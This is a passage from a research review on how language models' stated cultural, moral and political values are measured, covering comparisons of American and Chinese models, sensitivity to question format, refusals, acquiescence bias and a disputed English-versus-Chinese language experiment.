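| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Indulgence | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

Five of the six gaps between countries are still in the same direction as in the human scores, and the sixth, on uncertainty avoidance, is practically zero. But the gaps are small on a scale that runs from −2 to +2. On every dimension, the two American models differ more from each other than the American average differs from the Chinese average.

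In the same data, when all four models answer in English, each American model's answers are closest to those of a Chinese model, and vice versa. Summed over the six dimensions, the difference is 0.75 between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.81 between GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5, compared with 2.88 between the two American models and 3.08 between the two Chinese models.

Negru and colleagues discuss where DeepSeek-R1 departs from the expected Chinese pattern, such as in its low score on power distance. They suggest that Qwen may reflect China's Confucian respect for hierarchy and DeepSeek China's socialist ideal of equality. That could be right, but if high and low scores both fit Chinese culture, no score could be evidence against the theory. They also offer a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek designed its model with international users in mind.

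### Larger comparisons

Testing whether a model's country of origin affects its answers requires more than two models per country, because otherwise one unusual model can look like a national trait. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compares ten American and ten Chinese models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with thousands of people from both countries. One questionnaire covers six moral concerns, including care, loyalty and purity. The other consists of 19 World Values Survey items on whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. The researchers standardised each respondent's ratings to remove any general habit of giving high or low numbers, so the comparison is about which items a respondent rates higher than others.

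On both questionnaires, the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, even though the researchers compared Chinese participants with answers the models gave in Chinese, which should have favoured a Chinese result. On the World Values Survey items, the models' similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral questionnaire, the researchers found no reliable effect of a model's country of origin.

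The moral questionnaire is the weaker of the two tests because it doesn't separate the Chinese and American participants well. The average Chinese answers were slightly more similar to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants. The World Values Survey items separate the two groups well, but five of the models refused to answer some of them, so that comparison leaves those models out.

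Much of the models' lean toward American answers on these items comes from a few subjects. The models and the Americans found homosexuality and casual sex more justifiable than the Chinese participants did, and corporal punishment less justifiable. The Chinese models were, if anything, slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones. Because the comparison includes only two countries, any respondent with liberal views on sex will look American. Tao and colleagues' results suggest that Sweden or the Netherlands might have matched the models better.

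The way Chinese models are trained may explain why they give such answers. About half of the text on the internet is in English, and the researchers mention OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained its models on the output of GPT models. Developers everywhere also train their models to be harmless, which is similar to what the moral questionnaire calls care. The Americans and the models rated care above every other concern, while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings.

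Other designs give similar results. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, GPT-5 best matched Chinese opinion when answering in English, scoring 0.835, ahead of Qwen 2.5 (0.827) and DeepSeek-R1 (0.817). *CCD-Bench* (2025) grouped 17 models by the cultural leanings of their choices. Models from the same company were usually in the same group, but DeepSeek and Qwen were in different groups, each with American models. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), models divided social budgets for Spain and Germany, and the most similar pair was DeepSeek and the American model Claude. Their allocations for Spain had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.80 for Claude and GPT-4o.

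A different kind of test compares models with how governments vote at the United Nations. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) placed models on the same scale as the five permanent members of the Security Council. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were all farther from the United States than from any of the other four, and DeepSeek was closest to France. One likely reason is that the test used resolutions the General Assembly had adopted. Models tend to endorse the humanitarian and multilateral language in these resolutions, while governments vote with their interests in mind.

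### Where origin does show

Some studies do find a difference between Western and Chinese models. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), a four-page workshop paper, reports that Western models put "Autonomy" first and Chinese models put "Harmony" first. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares ChatGPT with ErnieBot, from the Chinese company Baidu, and finds distinct cultural outlooks. But with only one model from each country, this comparison can't separate a national difference from a difference between two companies.

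The clearest evidence concerns politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024) had models describe prominent political figures and found that the assessments differed depending on the region a model came from. It also found divisions within countries, such as between Chinese models focused on the domestic market and those focused on the international one.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) measured how often models that answer questions about images presented a subject in line with the Chinese state's position. When prompted in Chinese, seven Chinese models did this in 18.7 percent of replies, compared with 6.4 percent for two models from elsewhere. In English, the figures were 7.1 percent and 1.6 percent. The gap came mostly from subjects on which people dispute an official account, and the two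 groups were much closer on harmless subjects.

These findings are compatible with the survey results. The Chinese government requires the country's developers to build socialist values into their models. A company can comply by training a model to handle a limited set of sensitive subjects carefully, without changing what it says about divorce or an ideal job. This explanation fits the results, but it is a guess because the companies don't publish their training data. A developer's nationality helps predict how a model will describe a contested event in Chinese politics, but it is a poor guide to the model's answers about family, work and morals, which are easier to predict from the specific company.

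### Knowing a society's norms and sharing them

A model can predict how people in a country would answer a survey without giving the same answers by default. It can also give similar answers by default while predicting theirs poorly. Tao and colleagues found both cases in GPT-4o. Its default answers were 4.10 units from Jordan's, but when they told it to answer as someone born and living in Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36. Its default answers were only 0.20 units from Finland's, but telling it to answer as a Finn increased the distance to 2.43.

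In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this kind of knowledge directly. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The scenarios combined 15 everyday behaviours with 10 situations. The researchers then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. Unlike a question about values, this is a factual question that a model can get wrong.

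All four models made the societies look too similar. For each scenario, the researchers divided the spread of the 90 estimates by the spread of the survey averages, which gave ratios between 0.43 and 0.49, depending on the model. Some of the spread in the survey is sampling noise, but removing it raised the ratios only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within a single society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than the participants did, so they weren't simply avoiding extreme numbers. Prompts in local languages reduced the shortfall in spread but didn't remove it.

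The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter. Across societies, the average correlation between their estimates and the survey results was between 0.23 and 0.33. They did much better on some behaviours than on others, with GPT-5 reaching 0.62 for kissing but only 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in matters they consider vulgar, which would give models more to learn from.

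One weakness of the survey is that about 70 percent of the participants were students. The researchers checked whether this could explain the errors, but the students' averages were almost identical to those of the full sample, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its estimates.

Finally, the models rated the same scenarios with no society named. These default ratings resembled the ones each model had given for the United States more than they resembled Americans' actual survey answers. For three of the four models, the default ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. In a comparison with the actual survey answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, depending on the model.

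Several of the survey studies ask about an "average person" or "average human being". A model may base its answer on a particular kind of person, and Eriksson and colleagues' results suggest that it often uses its representation of an American. A score close to that of the United States could then come from a poor estimate of people in general, even if the model has no settled preference for American values.

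## Format experiments: how far the answer depends on the way the question is put

Most country comparisons ask each question in one format, or average the answers over a few similar formats. If changing only the layout can shift a model's answers by as much as the difference between two countries, then finding that the model is closest to Finland or the United States means little. Researchers test this by keeping a question's meaning the same and changing its form, such as the order of the options, the opening phrase or the length of the scale. They also vary whether the model has to choose an option.

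### Having to choose

The Political Compass test has 62 statements and four possible answers, none of them neutral. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given this test to language models. Ten had used a forced choice, instructing the model to pick one of the offered answers. Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models, all now outdated, without that instruction. Four models answered none of the statements, and a fifth, a version of GPT-3.5, answered one. A Mistral model answered the most, about three quarters. In a sample of 100 replies without a usable answer, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 gave arguments for both sides, and only six were outright refusals.

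They then added pressure in stages, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-4 still gave few usable answers or none, while GPT-3.5 mostly complied. Llama 2 followed plain instructions to choose but stopped complying once the prompt mentioned the user's job. The same forced choice can therefore produce a full set of answers from one model and almost none from another, and the model would not have given those answers without being forced to choose.

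Khan and colleagues showed that adding a neutral option can make a model's apparent preferences disappear. Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries, and concluded that it valued American lives less than Chinese lives, and Chinese lives less than Pakistani ones. Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o on every pair of the 11 countries from that study, in both orders. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

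Khan and colleagues conclude that the ranking is largely a product of the forced choice, but that is probably too strong. Post-training would encourage a model to answer "no preference" when asked whose life is worth more, and a preference can exist even if it only shows when the model has to pick. A bias toward the first option can't explain the ranking either, because they presented each pair in both orders. Still, their result does show that GPT-4o doesn't rank lives by nationality when it is free not to. Which version of the question is more informative depends on whether a model will face such choices in use with no way to abstain.

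### Turning the scale round

In their main experiment, Khan and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all of which newer models have since replaced. They used 180 poll questions that people in 15 countries had answered. For example, a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life listed its options from "very important" to "not at all important" in one version and in the reverse order in another. The researchers also varied whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its full text.

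Neither change affects the meaning, but all five models changed their answers significantly. The researchers put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared the shifts with the between-country spread, a measure of how far apart different countries' average answers are. The shifts caused by layout often exceeded this spread, which was 0.114 for these questions.

Small changes in a model's answers are enough to reach that yardstick of 0.114. On a four-point scale, one step is a third of the full range, so a model only has to move by one step on about a third of the questions. The experiment can't show that models are less consistent than individual people, because no person answered the questions in both layouts. It does show that a single layout is not enough to tell which country a model's answers resemble.

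### A hiring decision

Khan and colleagues also looked for values that models don't state. They had GPT-4o rewrite each cover letter from a set of applicants for technology jobs in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. This gave 100 pairs for each of the six Hofstede dimensions. The five models then rated the letters, and the researchers varied how they asked for the ratings.

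Changing the scale between four, five and six points made little difference, at most 0.09 on the study's measure. Rating the letters side by side rather than separately had a somewhat larger effect, up to 0.17. Asking for two or three sentences of reasons along with the rating had the largest effects. It changed the preference on long-term orientation by 0.77 and on indulgence by 0.49, but hardly affected power distance (0.02).

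The models also took one of three roles: hiring manager, career coach or job applicant. Long-term orientation shifted by 0.37 and uncertainty avoidance by 0.34, although Khan and colleagues regard the roles as trivial variations that shouldn't affect the ratings. But the prompts differ in more than job title, because the hiring manager works for an organisation "focused on improvement and progress", an aim the other two prompts don't mention. A manager there has a reason to prefer a forward-looking letter, so part of the shift may be a sensible response to the instructions.

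### Guessing one value from another

Researchers who find that a model resembles a country on one subject often assume it will on others. Khan and colleagues tested this by having models answer the Hofstede questionnaire as people from 65 countries. They grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, then regrouped them using only some of the dimensions. They compared the groupings with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings are identical and about 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance.

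With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 with more dimensions, partly because five of the six already contain most of the information in all six. The published human scores behaved in the same way. Knowing how individualist a country is doesn't help much in predicting its attitude to indulgence. Because the six dimensions are only loosely connected in people too, a model that looks Swedish on individualism and Japanese on uncertainty avoidance isn't necessarily incoherent. Each model answered for only a fifth of the countries, so some of the apparent differences between countries may be differences between models.

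In the last test, the models answered the poll questions while playing a person from each of the 15 countries. With a persona prompt from earlier research, the average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. With a prompt that software had improved using half of the human answers, the ratio was 1.94. Khan and colleagues conclude that people from other countries are a better guide to a nation's opinions than a model playing someone from that nation.

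The first figure is suspiciously bad. If countries are typically at least 0.114 apart on a question, a ratio of 6.14 means the model missed the national average by 0.7 on a scale of length 1, and random answers would come closer. The prompt may partly explain this, because it tells the model to convince other readers that a typical person from the country chose the answer, which encourages exaggeration. The ratio of 1.94 is more believable, but it still compares one respondent with national averages. If a country's average is 0.5, the nearest answers a model can give are 0.33 and 0.67, so even a perfect imitation would miss by 0.17. Tao and colleagues found that a persona brought GPT-4o much closer to Jordan's national average, so personas sometimes work, but Khan and colleagues' results show that each prompt needs to be checked.

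### Noise on the cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad examined how precisely anyone can place a model on the Inglehart-Welzel map. They gave its ten questions to twelve models in English, with 30 versions of the instructions that come before the question. These combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of describing the respondent. They also sent one version ten times to see how much the answers varied by chance. From these results they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model *m* and question *q*:

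NSR(m, q) = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely a set of numbers varies. For each question, σ_seed is the spread of a model's ten answers to the identical prompt, σ_prompt is the spread of its answers to the 30 versions, and σ_culture is the spread of the different models' average answers. If a model's answers on a ten-point scale vary by 0.5 when the prompt stays the same and by 1.0 when it changes, while the models' averages vary by 2, the ratio is (0.5 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.75. A ratio above 1 means that the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

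Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the other 117 (42 percent) and above 2 for 14. The highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-trained model AceGPT on whether abortion is justifiable.

Changing the question's tone from neutral to another moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, but never moved Qwen2.5-3B by more than 0.11. On average, friendly and combative tones both moved models towards self-expression and secular values.

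Small distances on the map, such as the 0.20 units between GPT-4o and Finland, are therefore hard to interpret. When Nguyen and Ahmad repeated the exercise, GPT-4o landed 0.45 units from the reference position they took from the earlier study, more than twice the distance between GPT-4o and Finland. Their finding that models lean towards self-expression is more reliable, because all ten models they could place landed on that side of the map under the neutral prompt.

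### What the ratio misses

The ratio's weakness is that its denominator, the "signal", is the spread between models, so even a very steady model can fail when all the models share an opinion. Suppose twelve models all average close to 8 out of 10 on a question, with a spread of only 0.1. A model whose answers vary by 0.15 gets a ratio of 1.5 and fails. On another question, where the models' averages have a spread of 3, a model whose answers vary by 2 gets 0.67 and passes.

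Nguyen and Ahmad's own data show the reverse problem. The question on whether homosexuality is justifiable did well, with a median ratio of 0.57. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest of the twelve models, gave a different answer from its first one in 25 of the other 29 versions, and its answers had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale. To judge whether a model is closer to Sweden or Jordan, it would be better to compare the noise with the distance between those countries. The 2.41 map units are therefore stronger evidence than the 42 percent.

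Nguyen and Ahmad add the two kinds of noise together, which they describe as a cautious upper bound. The sum may be too high for the GPT models, because they answered at their default temperature throughout. Their answers to different wordings therefore also vary by chance, and the sum counts some of that variation twice. For Claude the sum is too low, because its repeated answers showed no variation under the settings the researchers used.

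Nine of the twelve models are also small enough to run on an ordinary computer, with at most eight billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. These nine failed on 46 percent of their pairs, compared with 30 percent for the other three. But size doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o failed on six of its ten questions and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini failed on only two.

A low ratio doesn't make an answer meaningful either. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-3B were the steadiest models, each with a median ratio of zero, but they were about seven map units apart. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge that their ratio tests reliability (whether repeated measurements agree) and not validity (whether the questions measure what they are supposed to).

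### Refusals

The two models missing from Nguyen and Ahmad's map are Llama 3.1 8B, which refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion in all 30 versions, and AceGPT, which refused the one on national pride. Purely as an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad counted AceGPT's refusal as a middle answer, which placed the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. A refusal can therefore hide a model's position, and replacing it with a neutral answer can give the model a position it doesn't hold.

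Refusals are most likely on subjects that developers consider sensitive, and Nguyen and Ahmad point out that these are often the subjects that best separate countries. A map of models therefore leaves out the most cautious ones. Rewording a question to avoid a refusal can also make it less reliable. When the researchers asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, that question became the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. Restoring the survey's wording brought the ratio down to 0.95.

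The language of the prompt also affects how many answers are usable. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Persian had the highest rates of unusable replies and English the lowest, between 0.3 and 1.8 percent depending on the model. Researchers who compare languages should check that they are comparing answers to the same questions.

### Agreeing whatever the statement

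People tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of content. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, and one estimate of the effect is around 10 percent. It matters for value probes because a model that agrees with everything will seem to hold whichever view most items present, whether egalitarian or hierarchical.

Researchers can detect it by also asking the reverse of each statement. Someone who agrees that unpaid internships should be banned ought to disagree that they should remain legal. Let A be the share of statements a respondent accepts and R the share of reversed statements. If the respondent's real support is p, and a habit of agreeing adds b to both shares, then:

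A = p + b

R = (1 − p) + b

Adding the two equations gives b = (A + R − 1)/2, and subtracting them gives p = (A − R + 1)/2. A model that accepts 70 percent of the statements and 50 percent of the reversals therefore has real support of 60 percent and a habit of agreeing that adds 10 percentage points to both rates. The calculation only works if the two statements are true opposites. "Unpaid internships should be banned" and "companies should offer more unpaid internships" are not, because someone can consistently reject both.

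Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models on questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause is valid. The neutral version asked the model to choose between "valid" and "void". Other versions asked it to say yes or no to whether the clause was valid, whether it agreed that the clause was valid, or whether it disagreed. In English, all five models rejected the first option more often in the yes-or-no versions than in the neutral one. Braun concludes that models, unlike people, lean towards "no", whether or not "no" means disagreeing. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

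His published counts for English also allow the check with reversed questions, which gives a different result. A consistent respondent's rates of "yes" answers to the agree and disagree versions should add up to 100 percent.

| Model | Chose the first option in the neutral version | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Lean towards "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | 13 points |
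| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | 10 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | 14 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | 15 points |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −1 point |

By this measure, four of the models lean towards "yes" and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. The two results differ because they use different baselines. Braun compares the "no" answers with how often models chose the second option in the neutral version. But in the disagree version, "no" means the first option, and all five models said "no" less often than they chose the first option in the neutral version. The neutral version also always listed that option first, so a tendency to choose the first option could have inflated this baseline. The safest conclusion is that the form of the question changed the answers a great deal, and that the direction of any general lean is uncertain. The questions were also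 about documents, and many had a correct answer, so models may behave differently when asked what is morally right.

Older results on the Political Compass give a similar reason for caution. Röttger and colleagues compared forced multiple-choice answers with short opinion pieces that the same models wrote about the same statements. GPT-3.5 switched sides on 19 of the 62 statements and a Mistral model on 23. Every switch was from agreeing in the multiple-choice version to disagreeing in the free text. If the models had only lacked firm views, some switches should have gone the other way. A habit of agreeing in multiple choice, or of disagreeing in free text, would explain the pattern better, and reversed statements could have shown which it was.

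### The case for consistency

Other researchers have found models fairly steady. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They measured how consistent a model's answers were across different phrasings of a question, related questions on the same topic, multiple-choice and open versions, and translations. The large models, now outdated, were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so. Their consistency depended on the topic. Llama 3 was steady on women's rights but very unsteady on euthanasia, and people were uneven in much the same way.

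Comparing models with people is valuable, since no one should demand more consistency from a model than from a person. But Moore and colleagues' method tends to make models look more consistent than people, because it uses the probabilities a model gives to each option but counts a person's answer as all or nothing. If a model's support for euthanasia drops from 55 to 45 percent, its preferred answer has flipped, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its two sets of probabilities is only 0.007, while a person who changes from yes to no gets the maximum of 1.

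In the more recent case, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave three political questionnaires to seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, with ten different opening phrases taken from Röttger and colleagues. The choice of model accounted for at least 90 percent of the variance in the scores on eight of nine scales, and for 73 percent on the ninth, which measured attitudes to authority. The opening phrase never accounted for more than about 2 percent.

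This result holds on the economic scale even without Grok, the only one of the seven models to the right of centre there. Grok scored +3.0 on the Political Compass, while the others scored between −2.5 and −6.3, so including it widens the differences between models. With Grok left out, the model's share calculated from the published averages is still about 96 percent.

Models appear less sensitive to these phrases than they were in 2024. That year, switching between two of the same ten phrases moved GPT-3.5 by about 3 points on the compass, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the new study, the standard deviation across phrases was only 0.1 to 0.4 points. Some of the drop in sensitivity may come from the stricter answer format Sakhawat and colleagues used.

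These results seem to contradict Nguyen and Ahmad, who also compared noise with the differences between models, partly because of the arithmetic. Variance is a squared measure, so it makes small effects look smaller. A phrase that explains 2 percent of the variance has a standard deviation about a seventh as large as the one between models. A bigger reason is that a Political Compass score combines 62 answers, while Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio concerns one answer at a time. If the errors on separate questions are random, averaging 62 of them makes the typical error about eight times smaller. A model can therefore have a steady overall score and still give different answers about abortion from one prompt to the next. This supports claims about value orientations better than claims about single stated positions.

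Sakhawat and colleagues varied only the opening phrase, not the order of the options, the answer format or the tone. Averaging across those phrases wouldn't remove an error that pushed all the answers the same way. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) varied more and found that the prompt language, instructions, answer labels, option order and persona wording all moved Political Compass scores by noticeable amounts. Larger models gave clearer results in that study, especially within Google's Gemma family. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues found that phrasing could change scores significantly, while standard generation settings such as temperature had little effect.

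Concrete dilemmas may be less sensitive to wording than abstract statements. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models questions such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It compared 262 questions with reworded versions and found no reliable change in how often the models put the living subject first. This result is also an average, so changes on individual dilemmas could have cancelled out.

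Rewording a question can also change a model's answer when the question isn't about values. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but the models switched between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, in the worst cases on more than 23 percent of them. They often got at least one version right, which suggests that they had the knowledge but didn't always use it. Similarly, a model that changes its answer on unpaid internships may still lean one way on the subject, and a researcher would need to try several wordings to find out which way.

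## English against Chinese: a disputed experiment and its replication

Two research teams gave language models similar psychological tests in English and Chinese and came to opposite conclusions about whether the language matters. In *Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Lu, Song and Zhang tested one American and one Chinese model and found that both gave more group-minded answers in Chinese. Later that year, in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, Sun and Wang tested eight newer models and found only a few language effects, which pointed in different directions.

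The idea that language might matter comes from research on bilingual people. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* (Jia, Lam and Wang, 2026) describes a study in which Chinese-English bilinguals had more positive attitudes towards mental health issues when they read the same scenario in English. Psychologists explain this by saying that a language brings its associated culture to mind. A model hasn't grown up in either culture, but it has learned both languages from texts full of their speakers' opinions.

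### The original tests

Lu, Song and Zhang used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5, both now outdated. Four of their seven tasks measured social orientation, the degree to which someone puts the group before the self. In most of these, the models rated statements. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds* gives two examples: "I respect decisions made by my group", and a statement that people should stay with their group when times are hard. In a picture task, the models showed how close a person is to family, friends or colleagues by choosing between pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees.

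The other three tasks measured cognitive style. An analytic thinker explains behaviour by personality and relies on formal logic, while a holistic thinker pays more attention to context and expects circumstances to change. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives examples. In one task, the models judged how much a person's behaviour was due to character and how much to the situation. In another, they judged whether, if everything made of plants is healthy and cigarettes are made of plants, it follows that cigarettes are healthy. In the third, they estimated how likely two kindergarteners who fight are to become lovers as adults.

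In Chinese, both models chose circles with more overlap and agreed more with collectivist statements than in English. They also put more weight on the situation, rejected valid arguments with absurd conclusions more often, and thought change more likely. Only the social orientation tasks are directly about values. For example, someone can expect a childhood quarrel to end in romance without thinking that people owe their group loyalty.

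Lu, Song and Zhang also asked GPT for advice on advertising. One insurance slogan promised the customer peace of mind, and the other appealed to "Your family's future". GPT tended to recommend the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English. That could be good advice rather than a cultural leaning, since someone who asks in Chinese is probably advertising to Chinese speakers.

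Lu, Song and Zhang made the English answers resemble the Chinese ones with a one-sentence persona, "You are an average person born and living in China." Sun and Wang cite this effect as an argument against "intrinsic" tendencies. But Zhang and Lu told Dolan that they don't think AI has a culture as people do, and that the patterns probably come from the training texts. The teams therefore disagree more about how widely the language effect occurs than about what a model is.

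### What "medium to large" means here

Zhang and Lu describe their effects as "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Those standards usually refer to Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (spread) of the individual scores. By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

These labels were meant for studies of people, who differ widely. Lu, Song and Zhang ran each task 100 times per language on the same model, and repeated answers from one model can be nearly identical. As an invented example, suppose the average answer shifts by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. If the scores in each group have a spread of 1 point, as people's might, d is 0.2, a small effect. If a model's repeated answers have a spread of only 0.1, the same shift gives a d of 2.

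Jia and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 to rate a friend's depression from 0 to 100. In Chinese it answered 40 every time, and in English it averaged 62.87 with a spread of 2.48. The difference of about 23 points is substantial, but it is easier to interpret in points than as more than nine times the spread. They report an effect size (d) of 76.9, which doesn't follow from their averages.

The original tasks also had only 4 to 12 items each, according to Sun and Wang. If the Chinese wording of one logic puzzle makes its conclusion sound more absurd, all 100 runs will contain the same error.

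### Eight models and more questions

Sun and Wang tested four American models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) and four Chinese ones (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5 and Qwen3). Lu, Song and Zhang had not released their items or prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four experiments. They set the temperature to 0 and required the models to give reasons.

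In the first experiment, the models rated how likely a situation was to improve, from 0 to 1. In the second, they repeated the task on explaining behaviour. In the third, they gave yes-or-no judgments of arguments, and in the fourth, they rated the likelihood of a particular development in a relationship. The table shows how far each model's average in Chinese was above or below its average in English in the three experiments that used rating scales. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, one that would occur less than 5 percent of the time if language had no effect.

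| Model | Improvement (0 to 1) | Explaining behaviour (1 to 7) | Relationships (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.008 | −0.183* | +0.23* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.010 | +0.033 | +0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.005 | −0.025 | −0.10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.13 |
| Kimi K2 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.30* |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.025* | −0.008 | −0.10 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | +0.008 | −0.175* | +0.10 |
| Qwen3 | +0.015* | +0.567* | +0.03 |

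The third experiment produced no significant language effects. Across all four experiments, the study found seven significant effects in 32 comparisons (eight models in each experiment). Chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the seven are probably real, but four are increases and three are decreases. Only two, Qwen3's and GPT-4.1's on explaining behaviour, would remain significant after a strict correction for 32 comparisons, and they go in opposite directions.

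Counting significant results can mislead, though. On relationships, GPT-4.1's and Gemini's scores both rose by 0.23 points, but only GPT-4.1's rise was significant, because Gemini's answers to individual items shifted less uniformly. This difference in significance does not show that language affects one model and not the other.

A non-significant average also doesn't prove that there is no effect, so it matters how large the effect could still be. In the first experiment, the average difference over all models was 0.0053 on the scale from 0 to 1. With the published p-value of 0.15, this gives a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of average effects reasonably compatible with the data) from about −0.002 to +0.013. For relationships, the interval is roughly −0.08 to +0.07 points on the seven-point scale. The true intervals are somewhat wider, because the calculation treats the answers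 as independent although all the models answered the same items. Even so, both results suggest that the average effect was tiny under Sun and Wang's conditions.

Half of the scenarios in their first experiment included a sentence such as "People often grow, adapt, and change as time passes." Adding such a sentence raised the estimates by 0.165, about 31 times the average effect of switching languages.

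### What the replication could have missed

Those conditions may have suppressed a language effect. Sun and Wang's published prompt tells models to use only the information in the scenario, to assume nothing about unstated details, and to choose the neutral answer, 4, if details are missing. Its first example of an unstated detail is cultural background. If Chinese affects a model's answers by suggesting that the people in the scenario are Chinese, the prompt tells the model to ignore that suggestion. On relationships, the averages in both languages were between 3.07 and 3.93, so the models may have often chosen the neutral answer.

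The replication's experiments also differ from the original's, and they test the part of the original claim about values least. Sun and Wang present their first experiment as a replacement for the collectivism questionnaires, but its sample question is whether two people who disagree will get on better over time. A model's answer to that is weak evidence of whether it would respect a decision made by its group. The only other test of social orientation was the four-item picture task, in which ERNIE gave different answers in the two languages, as Lu, Song and Zhang had found, and the other models did not.

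In the second experiment, the models had to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. Lu, Song and Zhang had already found that a Chinese persona made English answers resemble Chinese ones, so their account also predicts little difference here. The models rated four statements per story, and the prompt asked them to weigh personal against environmental factors. The scoring is also a problem, because Sun and Wang report one average over all the ratings and don't mention reversing any of them. If some statements blamed character and others the situation, a model could switch from one explanation to the other, raising some ratings and lowering others, and its average might not change. Qwen3's higher average in Chinese might then only mean that it agreed more with all the statements.

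The third experiment is hard to interpret. Sun and Wang describe it as a test of whether models accept arguments whose conclusions fit collectivist values, but their results compare "knowledge-based" with "reasoning-based" tasks. The models were correct on 40 and 34 percent of these, which is worse than guessing would do on yes-or-no questions. The useful finding is that Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, the three models for which they report agreement between the languages, gave the same answer in both on 87 to 93 percent of items.

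Sun and Wang sent their critique to Nature Human Behaviour, which replied that the critique neither clarified the original study nor challenged its conclusions enough. That judgment is defensible on collectivism, which Sun and Wang hardly tested, but less convincing on expectations of change. On those, they tested more models on many more items than the original study did and found almost no average difference between the two languages.

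The two studies could both be right about what they measured. Sun and Wang accept that the original differences are statistically robust. They used newer versions of GPT and ERNIE and also changed the items and the instructions, so nobody can tell which change made the effect shrink. Running the original items on new models, with and without a request for reasons, would help to separate the effects of these changes. Two older models probably did shift towards group-minded answers in Chinese, but so far there is little reason to expect every current model to do so. Sun and Wang did not repeat the slogan test, so its result still rests on the original study.

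### Separating language from persona

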